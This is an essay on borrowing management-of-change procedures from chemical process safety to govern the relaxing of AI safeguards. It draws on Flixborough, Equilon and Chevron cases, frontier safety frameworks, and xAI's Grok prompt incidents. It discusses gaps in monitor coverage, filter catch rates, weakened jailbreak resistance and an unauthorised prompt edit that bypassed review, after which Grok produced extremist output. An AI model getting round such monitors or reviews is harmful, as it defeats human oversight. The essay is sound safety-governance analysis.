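# Management-of-change procedures from process safety as a model for relaxing AI safeguards

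## What management of change is, and what counts as relaxing an AI safeguard

Management of change is a procedure that chemical plants and refineries follow before they alter equipment, materials or ways of working. Someone describes the change in writing, people who know the plant look for ways the change could cause harm, and someone with the authority approves or refuses it. US law has required the procedure since 1992 at plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. AI developers face a comparable decision whenever they relax a safeguard, for instance by loosening a filter that blocks dangerous requests or dropping a test that a model previously had to pass before release. It is an open question whether the procedure would work for them. Plant accidents cannot settle that question, but they do show what the procedure is for. The standard example is an explosion in England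 in 1974.

### The bypass at Flixborough

Nypro (UK) made a raw material for nylon at a plant near the village of Flixborough. One section heated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, to 155°C under pressure and passed it through a series of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran downhill. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that morning, staff decided to remove the fifth reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart.

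The official account is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a court of inquiry that heard 173 witnesses. The court never established who first suggested the bypass, but it found that nobody at the meeting saw the connection as more than "a routine plumbing job". Only one person there, the engineer for that area of the plant, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the fifth reactor had cracked. Nobody there noticed that the two ends of the new pipe would sit at different heights.

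Nobody designed the bypass in the usual sense. The openings were 28 inches across, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff worked out that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that a straight one would hold the pressure, but the openings were at different heights, so the pipe could not be straight. Fitters welded three lengths into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows, which are flexible joints that take up expansion. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Scaffold poles supported the pipe from below, but nothing held it down.

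The missing calculation was short. Pressure inside the pipe produced an outward thrust of about 38 tonnes at each end. Because the ends were out of line, the two thrusts tended to turn the assembly, and only a sideways force at each bellows could resist the turning. If the ends are offset by 2e and the bellows are 2L apart, the sideways force is the thrust multiplied by e/L. At Flixborough this came to about 2.8 tonnes, although bellows should carry no sideways force. The Department of Employment inquiry conceded that engineers in 1974 could not have reliably predicted the pressure at which the assembly would fail. But they could have seen that it was unsafe, and the bellows manufacturer's design guide, which nobody at Nypro consulted, warned clearly against using two bellows out of line without adequate support.

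A proper pressure test would have made up for the missing calculation. Staff checked the system for leaks with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm², although the pressure could reach 11 kg/cm² before the safety valves opened. The British Standard for pipework called for a test above 11 kg/cm², and the inquiry thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass, averting the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, less than five days after the leak.

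The bypass held for two months. On Saturday 1 June, during a restart after an unrelated leak, pressure and temperature rose higher than they had since the pipe was installed, though no higher than careful operators might allow. The pipe gave way, and the vapour that escaped exploded with the force of about 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 more. It also damaged 1,821 houses outside the site. Many more people would have been killed or injured on an ordinary working day.

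Nypro also lacked a works engineer, who might have objected. The last one had left early in the year and the company had not yet replaced him. The man coordinating the engineering department in the meantime had mainly electrical qualifications, and the Department of Employment inquiry found no mechanical engineer on site with enough standing to insist on anything. An outside engineer who was available for advice told the inquiry that he would have refused to restart until someone had inspected the other reactors and explained the crack, but nobody had asked him. The inquiry found no evidence that Nypro put production before safety, but it thought the wish to resume production had led everyone to overlook the danger.

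The court found that the cause was the introduction into a sound plant of "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standard as the original plant. It also recommended that, after a significant modification to a pressure system holding hazardous material, a competent person recognised by the authorities should inspect and test the system before it runs again. When an important post is vacant, the court said, managers should take special care over decisions that its holder would normally make.

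Engineers still disagree about what caused the rupture. The inquiry blamed the conditions of the restart and rejected a rival theory that a smaller pipe nearby failed first. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a short account by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says a fire on that smaller pipe may have been the cause. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes another theory, in which water met hot cyclohexane and flashed into vapour. Work that HSE commissioned in 2000 confirmed that such mixing produces a sudden rise in pressure. The bypass breaks in each version, and HSE's list of failings still begins with a modification that nobody had fully assessed.

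The crack in the fifth reactor also came from a change that nobody treated as one. Staff had been diluting small leaks with cooling water that contained nitrates, which attacked the stressed steel until it split. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has asked whether a management of change review of the cooling water would have revealed the danger. It probably would not have, because reviewers can find only the hazards that at least one of them can recognise. Nypro's managers did not know that nitrates could crack stressed steel, and the inquiry suspected that much of the industry did not either.

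### The US rule of 1992

In February 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on dangerous chemical processes, which took effect on 26 May 1992. Paragraph (l) of the rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), covers management of change. OSHA's explanatory notice, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), calls managing change one of the most important parts of a safety programme, because many of the accidents the agency had reviewed began with some change to the process. It gives the example of Flixborough.

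OSHA's management-of-change paragraph requires employers to establish and implement written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities when the change affects a covered process. It exempts replacements in kind, which are replacements that satisfy the design specification. OSHA added "procedures" to the list of changes after Air Products and Chemicals pointed out that the draft seemed to cover only physical changes, and argued that a new way of operating deserved the same scrutiny. The addition matters a good deal for AI, because a developer that shortens a test or changes who may use a model has altered a procedure without changing any equipment.

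The employer's procedure must address five matters before any change. Industry made no comments on them when OSHA proposed them.

The technical basis is the engineering reason for the change, with evidence. Nypro's reason for its bypass was to resume production, but it had no evidence that the pipe would hold. The second matter is the effect of the change on safety and health. A hazard review, which is a structured search for ways the change could cause harm, belongs here.

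The third matter is changes to operating procedures, which are easy to overlook. At least one operator at Flixborough habitually let the pressure rise a little above its working level during start-up before venting it. The Department of Employment inquiry stressed that this practice was safe in the plant as originally designed. Somebody needed to check whether it was still safe after the bypass was installed, but the inquiry's account doesn't record anyone doing so.

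The employer must also decide how long the change needs to last, because temporary changes tend to become permanent when nobody sets a limit. Finally, the employer must establish who has to authorise the change. At Nypro, the post that would naturally have held that authority was vacant.

Before the process restarts, employers must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including operators, maintenance crews and contractors. Some companies wanted to limit this duty to operators, but OSHA refused because a contractor who has not heard of a change may cause an accident by doing the job the old way. Employers must also update the operating procedures and the file of safety information, which records such things as pressure limits, equipment and the design of relief systems. The next person to propose a change will rely on that file. The Environmental Protection Agency has a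 parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75, and the text in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) contains the same five matters.

Paragraph (l) leaves a great deal to the employer. It does not prescribe a method for reviewing the hazards of a change, although the same standard lists acceptable methods for the full hazard study that each plant must carry out and revisit every five years. Those methods include checklists, what-if questions and fault trees, which trace an accident back through the failures that could produce it. Paragraph (l) also does not require the person who approves a change to be independent of the person who wants it. A separate, non-binding guide, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor change, while a complex one may call for a hazard evaluation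 and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

OSHA deliberately stated what an employer must achieve and left the means open. The 1992 notice quotes an earlier OSHA report's warning that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology". That flexibility makes the rule easier to apply to a field like AI, where test methods date quickly, but it also lets a company comply with a thin review. If Nypro had used a form with five boxes, the men at that meeting might have filled it in quickly. They would still have had to write something in the first box about the technical basis for a bent pipe between two bellows.

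### AI safeguards, evaluations and safety frameworks

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as an alarm or a relief valve in a plant. The companies that build the most capable AI models use other kinds. A misuse filter is software that checks requests and answers and blocks those that would help with harmful tasks such as making a weapon. A monitor tracks what a model does and flags suspicious behaviour to staff. An access limit restricts who may use a model or what they may use it for.

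A required evaluation also counts as a safeguard. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, testers might have the model try to break into a series of practice computer systems and record how far it gets. The result can show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will put stronger safeguards in place. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

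The safety framework ties these together. It is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards must follow. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared as a pilot that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from twelve developers, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. They set thresholds at which the developer may pause a model's release or further development until sufficient safeguards are in place.

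The developer first evaluates a new model and compares the result with its thresholds. If the model has crossed one, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework calls for and checks that they work before releasing the model. Checking is the least settled step. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to document these checks in a structured way, modeled on the safety case, which is a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. Other hazardous industries have long used safety cases, so AI developers already have a precedent for borrowing from them.

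Outside reviewers think AI companies still have much to borrow from other high-risk industries. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), of the organisation SaferAI, judged that the companies' approaches often lack the systematic rigour of those industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks on four aspects of risk management, and the median score on each was 21% or lower. Such scores depend heavily on the criteria used. These criteria came from general risk management, and some may require practices that nobody has yet developed for AI.

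Nypro's engineers could have checked their pipe against a British Standard that other people had written, but an AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. A change to the framework therefore changes the standard by which people judge all the other changes.

### Four kinds of loosening

A loosening is a change that removes, weakens, narrows or suspends a safeguard or an evaluation requirement. The Flixborough bypass barely fits this definition. The plant's staff put a pipe in place of a broken reactor, removed no alarms or valves, and believed the plant was as safe as before. The US rule would cover such a case because it applies to nearly every change, including those that look harmless. An AI developer that reviewed only the changes it already regarded as loosenings would have a narrower procedure than the plants do, and would depend on somebody noticing that a change was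 a loosening.

Loosenings at an AI developer fall into four kinds, each shown here with an invented example:

- Rewriting a safety framework: the new version drops a dangerous capability from the list that the company promises to test for.
- Dropping or shortening a required test: outside testers who used to get three weeks with a model before release now get four days.
- Weakening a deployed filter or access limit: engineers retune a filter so that it blocks fewer questions about viruses, because biologists have complained.
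- Switching safeguards off for testing: a team disables the filters on a model for a week to measure how well it can hack without them.

None of these is wrong in itself. A filter that regularly turns away working biologists obstructs legitimate work, and a test of full hacking ability cannot run with the hacking filter on. Management of change also lets a plant make changes, but the plant must first set out the reasons and the hazards.

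Framework rewrites are the easiest kind of relaxation for outsiders to see, because the documents are public. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as saying it would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". A clause like that gives permission in advance for a later loosening. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers' commitments had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification.

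A revision can also tighten safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began another revision in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. The company's new monitoring is a stronger safeguard, but its computing overhead of about 20% makes it the sort of safeguard that someone will later propose to trim.

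Access limits provide a current example. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is a safeguard, so ending it will relax a safeguard, quite possibly with good reason, and somebody at Anthropic will have to decide what evidence is enough. A shortened test or a retuned filter is harder to follow from outside, because it may leave no public text to compare.

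A search found no AI developer that publishes a procedure called management of change, though companies may well have one internally or under another name. Anthropic's current policy has some of the parts. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes executive approval, external review and a public page that records changes between versions of the policy. From that description, the page would not record an engineer's adjustment to a filter, because it tracks the policy's wording. For a change of that size, the five matters in paragraph (l) translate into questions like these.

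| Matter to settle before the change | Question for an AI loosening |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | What evidence, apart from cost or a launch date, shows that this safeguard or test can be weaker? |
| Effect on safety and health | Which harms does the safeguard prevent now, and what would prevent them afterwards? |
| Changes to operating procedures | What must the people who monitor, test or support the model do differently? |
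| Time period | When does the original safeguard come back, or is the change permanent? |
| Authorisation | Whose approval does the change need, and who can refuse it? |

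## Deciding what counts as a change

People consider the five matters in the US rule only once somebody decides that a change is taking place. Otherwise, nobody writes down a technical basis, looks for hazards or asks for approval, and the work goes ahead as ordinary maintenance. Yet one person may make this decision in a few minutes with a work order in hand.

### Change or replacement in kind

The decision begins when somebody proposes or notices a difference. Suppose a refinery fitter has to replace a worn valve, and the storeroom no longer stocks the same make. The fitter checks the design specification, which lists the valve's required material and size and the pressure and temperature it must withstand. If the new valve meets the specification, it is a replacement in kind and can be installed without a management-of-change review. If it is made of a different alloy from the one specified,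 it is a change, even if it fits the same bolts and cost twice as much.

To decide whether a new valve is a replacement in kind, the fitter compares it with the specification, not with the old valve, because an exact copy of an unsuitable part is also unsuitable. Staff at a plant with no accurate specification can't make this comparison, so they judge by whether the new equipment looks like the old or whether the work feels familiar. The people at the Flixborough meeting judged the bypass by how familiar the work felt, although a bent pipe in place of a reactor could never have qualified as a replacement in kind.

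Calling a change a replacement in kind is much worse than the reverse, because it removes every later check, while reviewing a replacement as if it were a change only wastes some time on paperwork. Doubtful cases should therefore go to review. The exemption is still needed, because a plant that reviewed every gasket would overload its reviewers with trivial forms, and staff would soon look for ways around the procedure.

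In 2004 a consultant who worked mostly with food producers' ammonia refrigeration systems asked OSHA what paperwork exempt repairs require. In his example, a manager had looked at a new part and judged it a replacement in kind. OSHA (2006) replied that the plant did not have to keep a file to prove this to an inspector, though its safety information must still cover replacement parts. OSHA does not require a log of changes either, but it recommends tracking them, preferably in a database.

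OSHA's reading is sensible, since requiring a file for each exemption would defeat much of the exemption's purpose. But it means that a wrong exemption can leave no trace in the change records. OSHA expects employers to audit a representative number of their changes, and an auditor can sample only changes that somebody recorded. If a manager mistook a change for a replacement in kind, the auditor can't sample it, so the audit may find every file in good order and still miss the changes that most needed a file.

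For equipment, an auditor could still catch the mistake by comparing the parts list with the specification, but a changed procedure leaves no part to check. OSHA also lets employers discard records of procedural changes sooner. Employers must keep records of changes to chemicals and equipment for the life of the process, but they need to keep a record of a changed procedure only until the plant next updates its full hazard study, which may be up to five years. Many relaxations of AI safeguards are changes of procedure, so a developer that copied the US rule would be applying its weaker requirements to them.

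### The fire at Equilon

A plant can end up in a state that nobody planned for even when staff make no deliberate changes. This happened at the Equilon oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's bulletin *Management of Change* (2001).

The refinery had a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products such as petrol. The process leaves coke, a solid much like coal, in drums several storeys high. Operators normally fill one drum, switch the oil to an empty one, and cool the full drum with steam and then water. The steam opens passages through the tar for the water and drives off the remaining volatile oil. Workers then open the drum at the top and bottom and cut out the coke.

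On 24 November a storm cut the refinery's electricity. One drum had been filling for about an hour and was about 7% full. The power came back after two hours, but the steam took another ten, and by then the tar in the pipe to the drum had begun to set. Operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route.

The refinery had dealt with a partly filled drum once before, after an interruption in 1996. Staff cooled it with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for cooling and emptying partly filled drums, but nobody completed them. In 1998 the supervisor knew how serious the earlier incident had been, so he told the night shift not to add water and to let the drum stand.

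The next morning the supervisor met the operators to decide how to empty the drum. No engineer attended. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum, under the insulation, read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (about 430°C) for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor feared a repeat of 1996. The group decided that the drum could not be very hot inside and would be safe to open after they injected some steam. An operator connected a steam hose, but probably not much steam got through.

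Their precautions were for a different danger. They expected tar to drain out and worried about toxic fumes, so they limited the number of people and had the workers who unbolted the drum wear breathing apparatus. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, witnesses heard a whoosh and saw a white cloud. The vapour burst into flames and killed the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

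Only the material next to the drum's wall had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat kept breaking down the oil and created a pocket of hot, pressurised, volatile liquid. About 37 hours had passed since the power failed, but a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

Nobody at Equilon had fitted a new part or rewritten a procedure, so a narrow definition of change would not have triggered a review. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that management of change must also cover abnormal situations, changes to procedures and departures from standard operating conditions. It pointed out that before the fire, the staff were not facing an emergency that called for a quick decision, and had time to investigate the problem and send for an engineer.

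Staff can follow the Board's advice only if they can tell when conditions have become abnormal. The Board therefore recommended that operating procedures set well-defined limits for process conditions, and that companies train staff to recognise when a departure from those limits needs review. If the cooling procedure had stated how full a drum must be before the normal steps apply, the 7% figure alone would have triggered a review. The bulletin also quotes 1989 guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, which recommended a "variance procedure" for planned departures from normal practice. Staff would explain the departure, the reason for it, its hazards, the precautions and its expected duration. A suitably senior manager would approve it.

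A second accident in the bulletin shows how a plan can change unnoticed. In October 1998, sludge plugged a reactor at CONDEA Vista's detergent plant in Baltimore, three months after the company had changed its process. Two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The written instruction to the night shift was a single line about using steam to clear the plug, and workers injected steam continuously. The steam reacted with the sludge and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. The night shift could not have recognised that it was departing from the plan, because nobody had written down that the steam should be brief.

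The Board believed that an experienced team could have prevented the Equilon fire by managing the situation as a change. This is more plausible than a similar claim about the cracked reactor at Flixborough would be, because preventing the Equilon fire required no new discoveries in chemistry. An engineer could have found the danger with a standard calculation. But treating the situation as a change would have helped only if it had brought that engineer to the meeting.

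### OpenAI's exemption for derived models

AI developers also have to decide which changes need a new review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, incremental updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly more capable, and significant changes in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

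A footnote then narrows the rule for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a parent model it has judged to be below its High threshold. These models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the parent's outputs. Fine-tuning means training the parent further, often on narrower material, and quantising means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. A model reaches High when it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

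The footnote is roughly equivalent to replacement in kind. But while the fitter checks the new valve itself against its specification, OpenAI checks only the parent model against the threshold and presumes that models derived from it are below the threshold too.

There is a good case for this presumption. Quantising a model discards information, and a distilled model is usually weaker than the one it learned from. Developers make many such variants, and testing each one in full would take staff away from the models most likely to be dangerous. The footnote also allows exceptions. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes two parent models that suit the presumption, since neither reached High in any of the three areas that OpenAI tracks.

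The presumption is least safe for fine-tuning, because people often fine-tune a model to make it better at something. If a parent model is just below High in biology, a version trained further on laboratory protocols might cross the line. The framework says that capability tests should include fine-tuning if the weights will be public, since attackers could then fine-tune the model themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, gives further training as an example of what can materially change a model's capabilities and require an updated report.

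The assessment of the parent model may also be wrong. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model. If testers underestimated the parent, their mistake carries over to every exempt model derived from it. Someone also needs a reason to believe that a derived model has become more capable, and the obvious way to get one is a test, which the exemption makes less likely. A short automated test of every derived model would largely solve this problem. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows lighter evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model but does not require them.

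A derived model can also become easier to misuse without becoming more capable, and the footnote's exception does not mention this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and that it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The footnote would not have exempted these models, and OpenAI's tests caught the problem. The same weakness might have gone unnoticed in an exempt model, though it could probably have done less harm there.

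The exemption now covers less of OpenAI's work than it did in 2025. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattack ability, and in its report on GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, it rates both new models Critical, the next level up. The exemption doesn't cover models derived from any of these, so it now applies mainly to those with smaller or older parents. The footnote's wording may also change in the revision that OpenAI began in August. When a model has a more dangerous parent, OpenAI has to consider whether the parent's safeguards report still fits.

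OpenAI faced a similar question with o1, an earlier model. It explained in the system card, under *Scope of testing*, that it had improved the model after testing a near-final version, mainly in how well it followed instructions and formats. The base model was the same, so OpenAI judged that the earlier results on dangerous capabilities still applied. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the published results did not describe the model people were using. OpenAI may well have been right, but Mowshowitz could object only because the company had published its decision and the reason for it, neither of which the manager in the consultant's letter had to do.

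### The Grok prompt changes

A developer can alter a model's behaviour without any training. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. Its answers depend partly on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's message. Editing a few lines of this prompt can affect every answer. In May and July 2025, xAI had to explain changes that had badly affected Grok's answers.

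At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit unauthorised in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company had a review process for prompt changes but said the edit had "circumvented" it. It promised more checks and began publishing the prompts online. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

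AI developers could enforce this part of management of change more strictly than plants do, because software can block an edit that lacks an approval, while a plant cannot easily stop a determined fitter from installing the wrong valve. Evidently, either xAI had no such technical control to enforce its written process, or somebody had a way to bypass it.

The July failure had a different cause. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok began to echo extremist posts, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault, in the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok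 AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

Engineers may have reviewed the code, but nobody reviewed the new instructions because nobody knew the code would add them. More checks on prompt edits would not have helped, since nobody had edited the prompt. To catch a change like this, a developer would have to compare the full text the model receives before and after each software update and screen any difference.

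xAI had also changed the prompt on purpose a few days earlier. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and removed the line on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Early reports blamed this line. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes similar wording as part of the outdated instruction, so the two explanations may overlap. In either case, the explanation that the code update was to blame comes from xAI itself.

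### A design specification for a safeguard

Checking whether two prompts are identical is easy, but judging whether a new misuse filter is equivalent to the old one is harder because few safeguards have anything like the specification a fitter uses to check a replacement part. Such a specification could be built from the safeguard's measured catch rate, coverage and conditions of use.

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests or actions that the safeguard stops in a stated test. The *Preparedness Framework* already calls for a way of measuring each safeguard's efficacy and a threshold it must meet. Suppose the specification requires a filter to catch 95% of harmful requests, and a new filter catches 190 out of 200. That is exactly 95%, but with so few requests the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. At 92%, the filter would miss 8% of harmful requests, 60% more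 than the 5% the specification allows. An average can also hide a low catch rate for one kind of harm, so the specification should set a minimum for each kind.

Coverage means the models, languages, products and training runs a safeguard applies to. If harmful events are spread evenly across runs, the share a monitor catches is the fraction of runs it covers multiplied by its catch rate. A monitor that covers 60% of runs and catches 95% of the harmful events in them catches 57% overall. A newer one that catches 97% but covers only half the runs is worse, because it catches 48.5% overall. Such gaps in coverage do occur. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the runs in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

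Conditions of use are whatever else must be in place for the safeguard to work. OpenAI's newer monitor is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and must pause the activity if they cannot. If nobody is on duty to read the alert, the safeguard is weaker even though the software is unchanged.

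OpenAI's description of this monitor comes close to a design specification. It states which training runs and evaluations the monitor covers, how fast staff should respond and roughly how much computing power it uses. It does not give a catch rate, so an outsider could not judge whether a monitor that used less computing power was a replacement in kind. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds something like the operating limits that the Chemical Safety Board wanted. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so may no longer hold.

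A specification for a filter will go out of date faster than one for a valve, because people who want to misuse a model keep looking for new ways past its filter. The specification therefore needs a date and new tests against current attacks, even when nobody has proposed a change. Any edit to the specification must also count as a change. Otherwise a developer could lower the required catch rate and then call a weaker filter a replacement in kind.

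### Six changes screened

If a developer has specifications like this for its safeguards, anyone who proposes or notices a difference can ask whether the safeguard still meets its whole specification and whether the specification covers the situation. If test results or other evidence support a yes to both, the difference is a replacement in kind. If either answer is no or "don't know", the difference needs a review. The developer should also record each exemption in a line or two, which OSHA does not require, so that an auditor can sample the exemptions too. The six cases below are invented.

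1. Engineers move a misuse filter to new servers. The filter and its settings are the same, it gives the same answers on a stored test, and it responds within the time that the specification allows. This is a replacement in kind. The response time needs checking because some systems let a request through when the filter is too slow.

2. A developer quantises a small model that is well below its capability thresholds. Short tests find no new dangerous ability, and the model refuses harmful requests as often as the specification requires. This is also a replacement in kind, and the developer has evidence for it as well as a presumption.

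3. The developer fine-tunes the same small model on laboratory protocols for a biotechnology customer. This is a change. OpenAI's footnote might exempt it at first glance, but the training material is itself a reason to expect more ability in a dangerous area. Fine-tuning on restaurant bookings would raise less concern, though a quick check of refusals would still be worthwhile.

4. A new filter catches 97% of harmful requests and the old one caught 95%. The specification covers twelve languages, and engineers have tested the new filter only in English. This is a change, even if everyone involved sincerely regards it as an upgrade.

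5. An engineer tidies the code that assembles a chatbot's system prompt. The verdict depends on the assembled text. If it is identical in every product before and after, this is a replacement in kind. If a single old instruction has come back, it is a change, and xAI's experience in July 2025 shows why the engineer's own expectation isn't enough.

6. A monitor fails at 2 am, eight hours before the end of a long training run, and the team wants to let the run finish. This is a change, although nobody has deliberately altered anything. The specification does not cover a run without its monitor, much as the refinery had no procedure for a drum that was 7% full. The team should pause the run until someone who knows what the monitor was there to catch can join the discussion.

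## Changes that nobody proposes

When a monitor fails in the middle of a training run, staff have something to notice. But the conditions around a safeguard can also change over many years while the safeguard stays the same. Nobody then has a reason to fill in a change request form, and an old judgement that the risk was acceptable can stop being true without anyone reviewing it.

Engineers usually call gradual change "creeping change". The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) defines it as small, unplanned changes that can add up to a significant one. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Fuel leaks on Nimrods rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year. Nobody tracked the trend, because people expected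 old aircraft to leak. In September 2006, escaped fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the aircraft exploded, killing 14 people.

Ageing equipment is the most familiar form of gradual change. HSE's *Plant Ageing Study* attributed 28% of the major-accident leaks in a European database to ageing. These ageing-related leaks killed 11 people and injured 183.

### The pipe at Richmond

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California. Hot oil escaped, formed a vapour cloud around 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 survived, including a firefighter in protective clothing who got out of a burning fire engine. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its first findings in an interim report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013).

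The carbon steel pipe had been in service since 1976, carrying light gas oil away from the column that separates crude oil into its products. At high temperatures, sulphur compounds in oil react with the iron in steel and thin the metal. Refiners have known about this kind of corrosion since the late 1800s. By 2012 the pipe had lost 90% of its wall thickness near the point where it burst, and the remaining wall was thinner than a dime.

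Carbon steel had been a reasonable choice for the original plant, whose equipment removed hydrogen sulphide, the most corrosive of the sulphur compounds. Chevron took that equipment out of service in 1991 without a management-of-change review of the effect on the pipe. This was a deliberate change, so an ordinary review should have covered it.

The crude oil is a harder case. Refineries blend crudes from many sources, and over the years Richmond used more foreign oil. The sulphur content of its crudes rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012, an average of little more than 2% a year, although it jumped by 32% between 1998 and 1999. The oil entering the line also became hotter, from 625°F (about 330°C) in 1992 to 680°F (360°C) in 2002, which speeds up the corrosion further.

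Chevron held a management-of-change review whenever it introduced a new crude. These reviews considered general operating problems but not this type of corrosion. The blended oil also always stayed below the unit's design limit for sulphur. Each crude could therefore pass its review without anyone examining the combined effect of all the crudes on the pipe.

The CSB concluded that Chevron should have reviewed the rise in sulphur as a change in itself. By not doing so, the company had failed to follow the industry's code for inspecting pipes, which calls for corrosion experts to take part in such reviews. California's workplace safety regulator proposed fines of nearly $1 million after the fire, but none of its citations concerned the missing review.

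The pipe's thinning shows how misleading an old measurement can be once conditions have changed. The section that burst lost about a third of its wall in its first 26 years and another 57% of the original thickness in the next ten. In 2002 it was still about 0.216 inches thick, and the refinery's limit for discarding pipe was 0.14 inches. The section would have reached that limit in about 18 years at the average rate since 1976, but at the rate of the following decade it took about four.

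A Chevron inspector who examined the line in 2002 estimated that it had four years left. He noted that it was running 90 to 100 degrees above 550°F, the upper limit for carbon steel in that service. He recommended replacing it at the next major shutdown in 2007. Managers praised his work as "a save", but in 2007 they replaced only the piping beyond the pumps, because limited data suggested that the rest would last until 2011.

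Staff recommended at least six times in ten years that the line be inspected more thoroughly or replaced with a better steel. In 2009, for example, Chevron's corrosion specialists advised refineries to measure every section of such pipes once, but Richmond never did. Before the 2011 shutdown, planners decided against replacing the line, based on readings from its elbows.

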